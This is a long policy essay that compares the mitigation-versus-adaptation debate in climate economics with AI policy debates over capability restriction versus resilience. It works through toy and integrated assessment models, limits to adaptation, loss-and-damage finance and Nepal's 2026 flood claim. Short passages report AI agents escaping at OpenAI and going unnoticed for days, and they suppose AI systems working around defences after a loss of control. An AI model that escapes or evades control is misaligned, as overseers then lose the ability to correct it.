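Lamb and his co-authors give adaptation no entry of its own. They include it under their last question, which they call "surrender", as what remains if mitigation is impossible. This fits the old idea of adaptation as defeat, but it doesn't fit Tillerson, who was cheerful about the future and never said that emissions could not fall. His remarks are closer to the argument about living standards and to faith in technology, though the technology he had in mind was sea walls instead of clean energy. Under living standards, Lamb and his co-authors quote Lomborg as saying that a rapid end to fossil fuels would slow the growth that has lifted billions of people out of poverty.

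The typology describes arguments, not motives. It acknowledges that these arguments often contain partial truths, that people may make them in good faith, and that it cannot show how often they are used. Supporters of climate action can also cause delay. *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (Stern 2020) gives the example of people who insist on transformational change and reject smaller steps.

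For *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021), Coan, Boussalis and colleagues trained a computer model to recognise contrarian claims and used it to count them in about twenty years of text from conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs. John Cook, one of the researchers, describes in Skeptical Science (2021) how the claims fell into five main categories: warming isn't happening, people aren't causing it, it isn't bad, solutions won't work, and the science or the scientists can't be trusted. The claim that it is better to adapt belongs with the arguments that solutions won't work.

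Coan and colleagues found that the think tanks and blogs concentrated on attacking climate science and scientists, but increasingly challenged climate policy and renewable energy. The model sorts text into groups broader than "better to adapt", so the results give no separate figure for that claim. Researchers applied a later version of the model to five million tweets from 2022. Skeptical Science reports that more than half of the contrarian claims attacked people involved in climate science or policy, so the rough upper limit for adaptation's share is less than half. Tweets are short and often angry, though, so they may underrepresent longer arguments like Lomborg's. Adaptation is probably a minor theme in contrarian writing, but its share may grow as arguments about policy replace arguments about whether the planet is warming.

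### AI companies, resilience and binding rules

AI companies now face a similar suspicion. They sell the capabilities that a restriction would limit, so favoring resilience serves their interests, as favoring sea walls served ExxonMobil's. The same questions apply with capability modification in place of mitigation, so a reader can ask whether the company accepts any binding rule about what it may build or release.

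OpenAI is the closest match. In *AI progress and recommendations*, a statement from November 2025, the company called for an "AI resilience ecosystem", modelled on the software, standards and emergency teams that make up cybersecurity. It also wanted AI of roughly today's ability to spread with few extra regulatory burdens and without separate rules in each of the fifty states. In March 2025 it had asked the White House to override state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. But in the November statement, OpenAI expected ordinary policy to fall short for superintelligence, and suggested that developers might need to slow down as systems came closer to improving themselves.

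Campaign spending shows more clearly what some people in the industry oppose. Leading the Future, a political committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who favour light national rules over state ones. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on the safety of advanced models. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees to influence state elections. Resilience is not a prominent part of Meta's case, so opposition to state rules evidently doesn't depend on a belief in resilience.

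Anthropic took the other side. It endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI asked California to treat companies that met federal or European commitments as complying with state requirements. Anthropic's endorsement is only a partial answer, because SB 53 requires disclosure but doesn't stop a company from building or releasing anything.

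Lobbying filings are less useful. In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. The forms list the bills and subjects a company raised with officials but not which side it took, so a company that lobbied for a strict law and one that lobbied against it could file nearly identical forms.

OpenAI does better than Tillerson did on funding, since the foundation that controls it has named AI resilience as one of two areas for an initial $25 billion commitment. Whether OpenAI accepts binding limits is harder to judge. Its agreement with three rivals to "pace the frontier" is a form of capability modification, but the agreement is voluntary, and a company can leave it when another gets ahead. A federal law requiring the slower pace would bind every developer and could protect the companies from antitrust suits like the one their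 customers have filed. The companies have good reason to ask Congress for such a law if they want the restraint to last.

Another check is whether the companies' positions match their stated reasons. Opponents of state laws say that fifty sets of rules would burden small firms in particular and slow the United States down in its competition with China. The objection to fifty sets of rules is also a reason to support a single federal law, even a strict one. A company that makes this objection to a California law and then opposes a federal bill with the same requirements gives reason to doubt that fifty sets of rules were its real concern. The argument about China, however, applies to any American rule, and an international agreement would answer it.

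A financial interest can also favour regulation. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors, which Anthropic denied. If a financial interest were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit both OpenAI's case for light rules and Anthropic's case for stricter ones. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, bases her case for adaptation on falling costs. The strength of that argument depends on whether costs keep falling, even when OpenAI makes it.

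## How economic models divide effort between mitigation and adaptation

Bjørn Lomborg argues for slower emission cuts partly because he thinks other spending prevents more harm per dollar. Economists check such claims with integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate to compare the costs of policies with the damage they avoid. For many years, most of these models either ignored adaptation or included it only implicitly in their damage estimates. Newer models separate it, so economists can study how much to spend on mitigation and adaptation, and when. The answers depend heavily on a few assumptions, which are easier to see in a toy model with invented numbers.

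### A toy model

Suppose that warming would do 100 units of harm if nobody did anything about it. Mitigation removes a share m of the harm, and adaptation removes a share a of whatever is left, so people suffer 100(1 − m)(1 − a). Each policy costs 80 times the square of its share. Removing 10% of the harm therefore costs 0.8 units and removing 20% costs 3.2, because people use the cheapest measures first. A government that wants the smallest possible sum of harm and costs has to minimise

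100(1 − m)(1 − a) + 80m² + 80a²

Mitigation should increase until a little more would cost as much as it saves. If m is the level of mitigation and a is the level of adaptation, extra mitigation saves 100(1 − a) per unit and costs 160m per unit, and the two are equal when m = 0.625(1 − a). The same reasoning for adaptation gives a = 0.625(1 − m). Solving both equations gives m and a of about 0.38 each, with a total loss of about 61.5.

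If adaptation were impossible, the best level of mitigation would be 62.5% rather than 38%, and the total loss would be 68.75. Economists call two policies substitutes when more of one reduces the benefit of adding more of the other. Mitigation and adaptation are substitutes here because each leaves less harm for the other to remove, which would be true even if nobody became complacent. Using both still gives a lower total loss than using either alone.

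That last result depends on how steeply costs rise. If each policy cost only 40 times the square of its share, the cheapest plan would be to remove all the harm with one policy and ignore the other. That would cost 40, compared with 44.4 for the best even split.

If the model also includes 50 units of harm that mitigation can prevent but adaptation can't reduce, the total gains an extra 50(1 − m). The condition for adaptation stays the same, but mitigation now prevents 150 − 100a units of harm per unit. The best plan becomes m ≈ 0.90 and a ≈ 0.06. Adaptation then contributes so little that dropping it would raise the loss only from 79.5 to 79.7. The plan shifts toward mitigation mainly because adaptation can't reduce the extra harm, rather than because there is more harm. If adaptation could reduce it like the rest, the best plan would be 48% mitigation and 48% adaptation.

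Mitigation and adaptation can also be complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. This happens if adaptation works only below some level of warming. A wall built for one metre of sea-level rise does little good if the sea rises by two. Suppose that adaptation in the original model achieves nothing unless mitigation removes at least 70% of the harm. Without adaptation, the government would remove only 62.5%. It now does better to continue to 70%, where adaptation starts to work and the total loss falls to 66.4. Beyond that threshold, the two are substitutes again.

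| Assumption | Best m | Best a | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both policies available | 0.38 | 0.38 | 61.5 |
| Mitigation only | 0.625 | 0 | 68.75 |
| 50 more units of harm, which adaptation can't reduce | 0.90 | 0.06 | 79.5 |
| 50 more units of harm, which adaptation can reduce | 0.48 | 0.48 | 77.4 |
| Original harm, but adaptation works only if m is at least 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 66.4 |

### Taking the damage formula apart

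The economist William Nordhaus built DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which treats the world as a single economy. Its damage function converts warming into lost output. Nordhaus assumed that people would adapt in the best possible way, so the function already included adaptation, but nobody could vary the level of adaptation.

*AD-DICE* (de Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2009) makes adaptation a separate choice by splitting the damage formula into residual damage and spending on protection. It also estimates gross damage, the damage warming would do if nobody adapted. Removing a share P of gross damage through adaptation costs 11.5% of world output multiplied by P to the power 3.6, so doubling the level of protection makes it about twelve times as expensive.

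At 2.3°C of warming, the formulas in AD-DICE give gross damage of about 1.9% of world output. The cheapest response is to remove 30% of that damage through adaptation, which costs about 0.16% of output and leaves residual damage of 1.3%. Removing 60% would cost about 1.8% of output, nearly as much as the gross damage. Because the cost rises so steeply, full adaptation is never the best plan in the model.

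Over the two centuries the model covers, the best level of adaptation prevents between 9% and 45% of gross damage, with an average of 33%. De Bruin and colleagues found that people were best off with both mitigation and adaptation, followed by adaptation alone, mitigation alone and neither. They call the two policies substitutes, but the cost of each rises so quickly with use that a moderate amount of both is better than a lot of one, as in the toy model.

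Adaptation brings larger net benefits than mitigation until about 2140. Mitigation brings little benefit in the first 60 years because the climate responds slowly, so a government that looked only a few decades ahead would spend too much on adaptation and too little on mitigation.

Modelling adaptation explicitly did not reduce the emission cuts that DICE recommends, because the model had already assumed the best possible adaptation. Real governments may adapt less well. In the toy model, a government that can remove only 20% of the remaining harm through adaptation should raise mitigation from 38% to 50%. De Bruin and Dellink (2009), in *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions*, found that over-investing heavily in adaptation can be especially harmful too, because the cost of each further step rises sharply.

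AD-RICE applies the same method to a version of Nordhaus's model that divides the world into regions. According to the summary in *Climate Policy and the Optimal Balance Between Mitigation, Adaptation and Unavoided Damage* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2010), adaptation improves welfare more than mitigation when damage is low, and less when damage is high.

### Yearly spending and lasting protection

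Modellers distinguish between flow and stock adaptation. Flow adaptation, such as electricity for an air conditioner, protects people only while they are paying for it. Stock adaptation, such as a sea wall, costs a lot at first and then protects a town for decades.

The original AD-DICE treats adaptation only as a flow. People choose a level of protection for each ten-year period, and its costs and benefits both fall within that period. Adaptation therefore always pays for itself immediately and never takes money away from mitigation. This result follows from the model's setup, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't suit sea walls or early-warning systems.

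Bosello (2010) instead treated adaptation as a stock of protective capital, which changed the order. Mitigation came first because its effects take a long time to appear, and adaptation began only once damage was large enough to justify the expense.

AD-WITCH, the model that Bosello, Carraro and De Cian used, includes both kinds. It divides the world into twelve regions and has a detailed energy sector. Each region can build protection in advance, spend money each year as damage occurs, or pay for research, such as work on hardier crops, that makes the yearly spending more effective. All three draw on the same income as consumption and other investment.

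With moderate damage and a high discount rate, the best plan in the AD-WITCH model cuts emissions by 15% to 19% throughout the century. Adaptation spending rises from $2 billion in 2035 to $326 billion in 2060 and almost $3 trillion in 2100. Adaptation also weakens the case for mitigation, so emissions are 10% higher in 2055 and 30% higher in 2100 than they would be without adaptation. Total adaptation spending would be 16% higher without mitigation.

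Bosello and colleagues nevertheless call the two policies "strategic complements", meaning that the best plan includes both. Their figures show that the policies are substitutes in the stricter sense. The two teams got much the same result but describe it in opposite terms.

*Plan or React?* (Agrawala, Bosello and colleagues, 2011) compared AD-WITCH with a later version of AD-DICE that, like AD-WITCH, had both stocks and flows. When adaptation was the only climate policy, its benefits were about 1.8 times its costs in AD-DICE and twice its costs in AD-WITCH. These ratios are upper limits, because mitigation would leave less damage for adaptation to prevent.

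Adaptation begins at once in AD-DICE but only around 2025 in AD-WITCH, largely because the models make different assumptions about how the cost of protection changes as the world gets richer. In AD-WITCH, the dollar cost of a dyke stays the same while the town behind it becomes more valuable, which favors waiting, whereas in AD-DICE the cost of the dyke rises with the economy. Both assumptions are reasonable, so the starting date is a poor guide for a town deciding when to build.

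Under a limit on greenhouse gases that would hold warming to about 2.5°C, the best level of adaptation spending fell considerably in both models. Spending on lasting protection, such as sea walls, fell more than yearly spending. Sea walls and emission cuts both cost money now to prevent damage later, so emission cuts can replace sea walls more easily than they can replace yearly spending.

### What it costs to leave one out

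AD-WITCH gives two very different answers to this question. These are the gains over having no climate policy, added up from 2010 to 2100 and discounted at 3% a year:

| Policy | Gain in world output | Gain in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation and adaptation | 1.27% | 1.23% |
| Mitigation only | 0.98% | 1.18% |
| Adaptation only | 1.26% | 0.49% |

Leaving out mitigation reduces world output by almost nothing but loses more than half the gain in consumption. The two measures differ because output includes the money people spend on protection, which they can't also spend on food or housing. In the combined plan, adaptation costs $73 trillion over the century and mitigation costs $4 trillion.

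Consumption is the better measure of how well people live, and it favours mitigation if a government can have only one policy. AD-DICE ranks the two policies the other way round. Bosello and colleagues also conclude that, without catastrophes and with a strong preference for the present, adaptation is "unambiguously the preferred option", but they are comparing how much damage each policy prevents. A policy can prevent more damage and still leave people with less to spend.

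### Models since 2022

As warming gets worse, governments may move money from emission cuts to adaptation, which allows still more warming. A later paper, *Self-Adaptive Multi-Objective Climate Policies Align Mitigation and Adaptation Strategies* (Carlino, Tavoni and Castelletti, 2022), found this conflict when using DICE in the traditional way, which fixes a welfare-maximising plan at the start. The conflict is partly a product of that method, because the paper could resolve it by replacing the fixed plan with rules that adjust policy as conditions change, and by treating the temperature target as a goal alongside welfare.

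In *Near-term benefits from investment in climate adaptation complement long-term economic returns*, Duan, Carlino and Caldeira (2025) found that investments in adaptation pay back sooner than investments in emission cuts. The payback time for adaptation depends mainly on how fast protective capital wears out, while that for emission cuts depends mainly on the discount rate. Strict emission limits lowered the return on adaptation, but investing in both still gave the largest net benefits in both the near and long term.

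In September 2026, Amirmoeini, Bahn and colleagues released a more detailed model, *AD-MERGE 2.0*, which divides the world into 15 regions and includes both yearly adaptation spending and lasting protection. They ran it under current climate policies and under the emission cuts governments have pledged, each with and without the best possible adaptation. They also re-estimated damage and adaptation costs because they consider most existing estimates outdated.

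The people in these models have perfect foresight, so they never build a wall too low or in the wrong place. The *Final Response* to the paper's reviewers describes this adaptation as an idealised benchmark, not a direct policy recommendation. Real adaptation will probably achieve less for the same money.

### Thin data and distant damage

The models need figures for what adaptation costs and how well it works, but few exist. De Bruin and colleagues required adaptation to remove between 30% and 80% of gross damage at the point where they fitted AD-DICE to earlier studies. That range covers very different policies, and the 30% in the example above is its lower end.

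Some inputs to the 2011 comparison were even weaker. To estimate how well people can adapt to catastrophic events, Agrawala and colleagues relied mainly on a study of early-warning systems for Mexican farmers, and they kept their estimate low because the study was so narrow. For spending on countries' general ability to adapt, they used 1% of the world's spending on education and research, a share they call arbitrary.

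Earlier estimates suggested that the region Bosello and colleagues call transition economies would gain slightly from warming, in which case it would have no reason to adapt. But other studies reported adaptation costs there, so the researchers had to assume some damage. They aimed to rank the regions correctly and did not expect to match the data exactly.

The discount rate has a large effect too. It sets how much less a future loss counts than the same loss today. At a constant 3% a year, $100 of damage in 90 years counts as about $7 now. At 0.1%, it counts as $91. Nordhaus used a rate that starts at 3%, while the economist Nicholas Stern argued for 0.1% on the ground that later generations matter as much as the present one. This is how the choice affects the share of damage that each policy prevents in AD-WITCH:

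| Damage | Discount rate | Prevented by mitigation | Prevented by adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | High | 10% | 34% |
| Moderate | Low | 40% | 20% |
| About twice as high | High | 9% | 53% |
| About twice as high | Low | 43% | 30% |

Changing the discount rate reverses the order in both pairs of rows, but doubling the damage does not. Two people who agree on all the science can therefore disagree about whether to rely mainly on mitigation or adaptation, because one of them cares more about people born after 2050.

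### Disasters, rivals and unknown weather

AD-WITCH assumes that damage rises smoothly with temperature, and it leaves out very rapid warming and sudden large changes in the climate system. Even with doubled damage, the best plan in the model limits warming to 2.5°C at best. Bosello and colleagues suggest going further, by first setting strict emission cuts as a precaution against catastrophe and then using adaptation for the damage that remains.

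The toy model supports that order, since harm that adaptation could not reduce raised mitigation's share to 90%. De Bruin and colleagues add that once an ice sheet has begun to collapse, adaptation may be the only option left. Catastrophic risk therefore favours mitigation only while mitigation can still prevent the catastrophe. The gap in the evidence remains. Surminski, quoted by the London School of Economics in 2026, says that many studies still examine single risks and overlook tipping points and effects that spread between sectors.

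Another weakness is that many of these results assume a single planner acting for the whole world. Real countries share the benefit of their emission cuts with everyone but keep most of the benefit of their sea walls. When Agrawala and colleagues had each region in AD-WITCH act in its own interest, no region mitigated at all.

In the toy model, failure to cooperate increases losses much more when people can't adapt to its results. If the model's world is divided into ten equal countries, each bears a tenth of the harm and pays for its own policies. When each country considers only itself, mitigation falls from 38% to about 2%, adaptation rises to 61%, and the total loss rises from 61.5 to 67.9. Adaptation makes up for much of the missing cooperation. But with the 50 extra units of harm that adaptation can't reduce, the loss rises from 79.5 to 113.9.

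Regional models can represent some of these incentives. *International Cooperation on Climate Change Adaptation from an Economic Perspective* (De Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2010) used one to study why countries might cooperate on paying for adaptation.

In *Adaptation to Global Warming*, Naomi Oreskes and the LSE's David Stainforth and Leonard Smith raised a more basic objection, that nobody can estimate the cost of adapting without knowing what people will have to adapt to. Climate models of the time gave conflicting projections of whether summer rainfall would rise or fall in much of the American Midwest. A careful city in southern California would have to prepare for both a drier and a wetter climate, which would mean building waste water recycling plants, at a cost of billions of dollars, as well as controlling floods and stabilizing hillsides.

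They concluded that Lomborg had no basis for claiming that adaptation would be far cheaper than deep emission cuts. By the same reasoning, nobody could show it would be more expensive. They still thought that greater uncertainty strengthened the case for mitigation, because emission cuts lower the chance of extreme outcomes that nobody can predict in detail.

The objection is strongest for long-lasting protection such as reservoirs, because a city has to guess decades ahead when it chooses a reservoir's size. Yearly spending requires little foresight, since a farmer can wait to see whether summers become drier and then change crops. AD-DICE and AD-WITCH use a single forecast of damage, so they leave out both the cost of guessing wrong and the value of waiting.

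### What an AI version would need

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) describes DICE-AI, a version of DICE with an AI industry added to study AI's effects on the climate, including its emissions and its usefulness for adapting to warming. The model includes the assumption that by 2050 AI would achieve half of its maximum potential to help with adaptation. It doesn't compare ways of handling dangerous AI capabilities.

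A model that did so would put capability restriction in the place of mitigation. It would need at least these inputs:

- **The harm without adaptation.** Climate models calculate damage from the average temperature. AI has no single equivalent, so a researcher would probably have to take one capability at a time, such as help with hacking, and estimate the harm at each level of diffusion.
- **What restriction achieves and costs.** Withholding a model may delay diffusion by months or years without preventing it. The cost includes the good uses that people lose in the meantime.
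- **What adaptation achieves and costs.** Hospitals need yearly spending on security staff as well as lasting investment in safer systems. If attackers learn to defeat a new defence within two years, it has to pay for itself in that time.
- **The harm that adaptation can't reduce.** This includes any level of capability above which defences stop working.
- **Who decides.** A single government, a few cooperating companies and a dozen rivals would produce different results from the same costs.

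Some disagreements about AI policy are about these inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, so in their view almost all the harm is beyond the reach of adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and have time to adjust, so in their view little of the harm is beyond its reach. Helen Toner wants limited restrictions so that hospitals and power companies have time to prepare. In her argument, restrictions and preparation are complements, because a defence that takes three years to build is of little use if the capability spreads in one.

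A model couldn't settle these disagreements, because its builder would have to choose the inputs, but it could show which disagreements matter most. The toy model starts with 100 units of harm. Adding 10 units that adaptation can't reduce changes the best plan from 38% prevention and 38% adaptation to 49% prevention and 32% adaptation.

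## Harms that adaptation cannot absorb

In the toy model, harm that adaptation couldn't reduce shifted the best plan towards prevention. Climate researchers have tried to find where such harm begins in the real world, a point they call a limit to adaptation.

### Soft and hard limits

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment *Summary for Policymakers* defines an adaptation limit as the point at which adaptation can no longer protect someone's goals, or a natural system's needs, from intolerable risk. The limit is soft if measures that would provide this protection may exist but are not yet available, usually because money is short or institutions are weak, and hard if no such measure is possible.

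The people of Boigu, a low-lying Australian island, are approaching a soft limit to adaptation, according to an IPCC chapter. They want to stay. Their sea wall and drains no longer keep out high tides, so they have raised their houses, but salt water stands for long periods after floods and damages the soil and infrastructure. The island has little high ground, and the community lacks the money and expertise for better defences. Outside help could overcome this limit. If help doesn't come and the sea keeps rising, the island could become uninhabitable, which would be a hard limit.

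The islanders could then move and make a living elsewhere, but they would have given up their goal of staying. The IPCC counts that as passing a limit to adaptation, so the limit depends partly on what people want to keep.

Soft limits also depend on wealth. In Bangladesh, wealthier farmers cope with riverbank erosion by changing what they plant and when. Poorer households can't get the credit to do this. They turn to gardening and keeping animals, which don't bring in enough, and many look for other work or migrate.

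Most hard limits are in nature. Restoring and managing coral reefs stops being effective above 2°C of warming, and shading them from the sun stops being effective above 3°C. Atolls and other small islands may run out of fresh water as droughts lengthen and the sea rises. The IPCC expects their supplies to be beyond recovery by about 2060 with intermediate emissions and by about 2040 with very high emissions. People face limits too. In Europe, extreme heat would kill about 30,000 people a year at 1.5°C and up to 90,000 at 3°C. Above 3°C, people and health services could no longer adapt.

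These temperatures are rough estimates. The IPCC drew on a review of 1,682 studies of how people adapt, but most of the evidence is about obstacles such as poverty, and little of it links a limit to a particular amount of warming. The speed of change also matters. The IPCC's *Adaptation as a response strategy* (2007) suggests that societies might cope with even a major rise in sea level if it took many centuries.

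### Why limits made adaptation an addition

Adaptation cannot replace emission cuts once warming passes a hard limit, beyond which no amount of spending prevents the harm. If a reef dies at 2°C, restoration will not save it, so keeping the reef requires keeping warming below 2°C. If adaptation had no such limits and only became more expensive with each degree of warming, it could in principle replace emission cuts, and the choice between them would depend on cost.

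Warming also destroys some of the means of adapting. Wetlands and reefs protect coasts from storms, but above 1.5°C of warming, some of these ecosystems can no longer adapt and stop providing that protection. Cutting emissions preserves them, so mitigation makes adaptation more effective.

Limits to adaptation are also an argument for funding it, because money can push back the soft limits. But they don't settle how far to cut emissions, since someone who cares little about reefs may accept losing them, and people suffer losses well before any limit is reached. The IPCC acknowledges that even effective adaptation doesn't prevent all damage.

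### A third category

Negotiators call the harm that countries suffer despite adaptation "loss and damage". The idea predates the climate convention. In 1991, Roberts and Huq recount, Vanuatu proposed an international fund and an insurance pool against sea-level rise on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States. Developed countries would have had to pay into the pool. The convention included neither and only asked governments to consider funding and insurance.

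The phrase "loss and damage" first appeared in an official text of the climate talks in the Bali Action Plan of 2007, shortly after an IPCC report warned that some systems would reach thresholds beyond which they might be unable to adapt. The island states then proposed combining insurance against extreme weather, compensation for gradual damage and help with managing risk.

In November 2013 governments met in Warsaw, days after Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines. They set up the Warsaw International Mechanism to improve knowledge of loss and damage, coordinate organisations and promote support, but gave it no fund of its own. After a last-minute argument over wording, they acknowledged that loss and damage sometimes "involves more than" what adaptation can reduce. They still placed the mechanism under the Cancún Adaptation Framework, so loss and damage began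 as a branch of adaptation policy.

Mechler (2020), in *Loss and Damage and limits to adaptation*, suggested that policy in this area could push back soft limits before people reach them, and provide financial, technical and legal support where people have passed a hard limit. The first purpose is hard to tell from ordinary adaptation, while the second is closer to what Vanuatu wanted.

Governments agreed in 2022 to create a Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, 31 years after Vanuatu's proposal, and set it up the following year. Supporters had wanted the biggest historical emitters to pay reparations, but the fund relies on voluntary pledges from governments.

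### Nepal's claim

On 26 August 2026 an avalanche of rock and ice in the Himalayas set off floods that killed more than 1,400 people and left thousands missing. *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (Arasu, 2026) reports that climate change was a key factor in destabilising the mountainside. Nepal asked the UN climate fund for $20 million, the most a country can request in a single application.

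Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) calculates that the $20 million claim equals 0.7% of the $2.7 billion in damage and economic losses that Nepal estimates, and 0.3% once the cost of recovery and reconstruction is added. But one of Nepal's negotiators described the request as money for a rapid response and said it would be "a peanut" if spent on rebuilding. Other donors had given about $102 million by the end of September. Nepal is also taking on more loans to rebuild, according to The Kathmandu Post's *After Nepal’s recent disaster, it wants to test whether COP31 can deliver* (2026).

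The response has not been rapid. The fund's board held an emergency meeting on 22 October and provisionally set aside the $20 million, the first money it had earmarked for any country. During COP31 in November, Nepal still had to submit a formal proposal and win final approval, and the fund had announced no payment date (Shrestha, Milko and Arasu, 2026, *At COP31, Nepal pushes for billions to help disaster survivors*). The fund has about $822 million in pledges and 176 requests totaling $2.8 billion. The Stockholm Environment Institute estimates that lower-income countries will need $400 billion to $1.6 trillion a year by 2030.

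COP31 did little to change this. Bittle (2026), in *Nepal hoped for flood aid at COP31. It got nothing*, reports that the summit itself brought Nepal no flood aid. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, an account for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes how the text on the fund shrank. An early draft included a request that the board prioritize rapid payments and consider triggers that would release money after an extreme event. The European Union objected that singling out rapid payments amounted to micromanaging the board. The final text only encourages the board to learn from experience and omits an earlier sentence about adequate and predictable resources.

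The EU had already tried to limit what the October decision would mean for later disasters. AFP's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026) quotes the EU's representative as saying that the decision offered lessons but was "not a precedent". A Pakistani official replied that the EU should not decide how far those lessons extended.

Nepal's flood doesn't prove that the country had reached a hard limit. Better monitoring of slopes and faster warnings across the border might have saved lives, although such floods can cross a border within minutes. Loss and damage therefore includes both unavoidable harm and harm that more spending on adaptation could have prevented.

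### Which AI harms leave society able to respond

The IPCC's question about limits to adaptation, which is what people can still do after a given harm, also applies to AI. People can still adapt after some irreversible harms. If a patient dies because hackers shut down a hospital, the death is irreversible, but the hospital can still replace its systems and protect the next patient.

| Harm | What people can still do afterwards | Where adaptation might reach a limit |
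|---|---|---|
| Fraud and fake media | Banks can refund victims and change their checks; courts and newspapers can correct the record | People stop believing genuine evidence as well |
| Job loss | Governments can pay benefits and fund retraining | Tax revenue falls too far to pay for them |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Engineers can restore power and water, then fix the flaw | The attack also disables what engineers need for repairs |
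| Engineered pandemics | Survivors can develop vaccines and tighten laboratory controls | Too many doctors, scientists and essential workers are dead or ill |
| Permanent loss of control to AI systems | Nothing that the AI systems can prevent | Immediately, by definition |

Only the last harm is a hard limit by definition. A pandemic could leave governments working, destroy them, or fall somewhere in between, depending on the pathogen and how well hospitals have prepared.

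Less severe harms can also reduce a society's capacity to respond. The IPCC reports that climate disasters reduce growth and make borrowing more expensive for vulnerable countries, which leaves them less money to prepare for the next disaster. Some studies find that economies recover in about two years, while others find effects of cyclones 15 to 20 years later. Job loss from AI could have a similar effect if a government that depends on income tax lost revenue just as more people needed benefits. A government that could manage one wave of layoffs might then be unable to manage a series of them.

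Many limits to climate adaptation are local, so unaffected places can help. If the island of Boigu becomes uninhabitable, the rest of Australia can take its people in. If people around the world permanently lost control to AI systems, there would be no unaffected country to help. AI also has no equivalent of the 2°C estimate for reefs, because nobody knows at what level of capability defences would stop working, or whether such a level exists.

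### The argument from irreversible catastrophe

Societies often adapt by learning from harm. Regulators did so after the Flash Crash, and a bank that loses money to a new kind of fraud changes its checks. But this works only if people survive the harm and keep the power to change things. If AI systems took permanent control, people might understand what had gone wrong but be unable to act on it. Supporters of capability restriction conclude that society has to prevent such a harm the first time, and that adaptation is the wrong tool for it.

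Some adaptation acts before the harm, so the second half of that conclusion doesn't follow, though the first half is sound. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, which denies an attacker the means to build a virus. Disease monitoring can catch an outbreak while it is small. In the scheme of Bernardi and colleagues, only remedy has to come after the initial harm.

Defences against a catastrophe have to meet a much higher standard, though. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 groups each try once to obtain a dangerous virus, and screening has a 99% chance of stopping each one. A defence that good would prevent nearly all losses from fraud, but it leaves a 63% chance that at least one group obtains the virus.

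| | Screening stops 99% of attempts | Screening stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts | 63% | 10% |
| 10 attempts | 10% | 1% |

Capability restriction could reduce the number of attempts by keeping models that help with them away from most people. Cutting attempts tenfold lowers the risk about as much as making screening ten times less likely to fail, and doing both lowers it much further. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to spend more on all forms of prevention, but it doesn't show whether restriction or screening reduces risk more for the same money.

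The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, which overstates how well screening works. Attackers can learn from one another's failures, and one who finds a supplier that doesn't screen can tell the rest.

Advance defences are weakest against loss of control, because the AI system itself might look for ways around them. Helen Toner left this risk out of her case for adaptation. Early detection could still help if institutions lost control gradually, by handing over more and more decisions. A government could check every year whether its officials could still run essential services without AI, and stop delegating if they couldn't. A sudden loss of control would give it no time to do so.

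Near misses are another way to learn without suffering the full harm. When AI agents escaped at OpenAI in July, people kept control and could study what had happened. But the company allegedly took days to notice, and people can't learn from a near miss they don't notice. A run of minor incidents also does not prove that the first serious one will be survivable. Much of the disagreement over whether to halt AI development is about how much weight to give the possibility that it won't be.

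### Who would be owed compensation

Nobody could pay compensation for a permanent loss of control, so compensation matters only for harms that leave courts and governments working. Fraud victims and hospitals hit by cyberattacks have measurable losses. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have losses too, but they would depend on benefits, because automating a task is normally lawful and usually gives them no legal claim.

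People in countries that develop no advanced AI and gain little from it may have the strongest moral claim. Nepal's prime minister made the equivalent argument about climate change at the UN in September, when he said his country was suffering from a crisis it had not created.

It may be easier to identify who should pay for AI harms than for climate damage. Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so nobody can trace a flood to one power station. Investigators may be able to trace a cyberattack on a hospital to one company's model, especially if the company keeps records of how customers use it. Tracing the attack is much harder when the attacker runs a model with public weights on a private computer, or combines several models. Even if investigators succeed, a court still has to divide the blame among the developer, the attacker and the hospital, if it neglected its security.

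The climate fund's record shows the danger of waiting until after a disaster to arrange the money. Nepal had to appeal for help while thousands of its people were missing, and then wait for a special meeting. To avoid this with AI, a government could charge developers a levy in advance and define the events that release payments, much as the dropped COP31 draft proposed for extreme weather. It would also need to set the levy high enough to cover likely claims, since the climate fund received requests for more than three times what countries had pledged.

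The record is much more relevant across borders than within a single country, where a legislature can force companies to pay. If criminals used an American company's model to shut down a hospital in Nepal, the hospital would have to sue abroad or rely on foreign governments to contribute voluntarily.

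## Why adaptation is short of money

The fund Nepal applied to after its flood pays for harm that has already happened. Money to prevent such harm is also short. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measures the shortage every year in its *Adaptation Gap Report*, which compares what developing countries need for adaptation with the public money they receive for it from abroad.

UNEP published the 2026 edition of its adaptation report on 4 November, just before COP31. According to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026), UNEP estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, and that they received between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, about a tenth of the need. The estimate leaves out what private companies must spend to protect themselves, which could double the total.

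The comparison is between funding in 2024 and needs in 2035, so it shows how much funding has to grow, not how far short countries fell in 2024. Funding has nearly stopped growing. The 2024 total was only about $1 billion higher than the year before.

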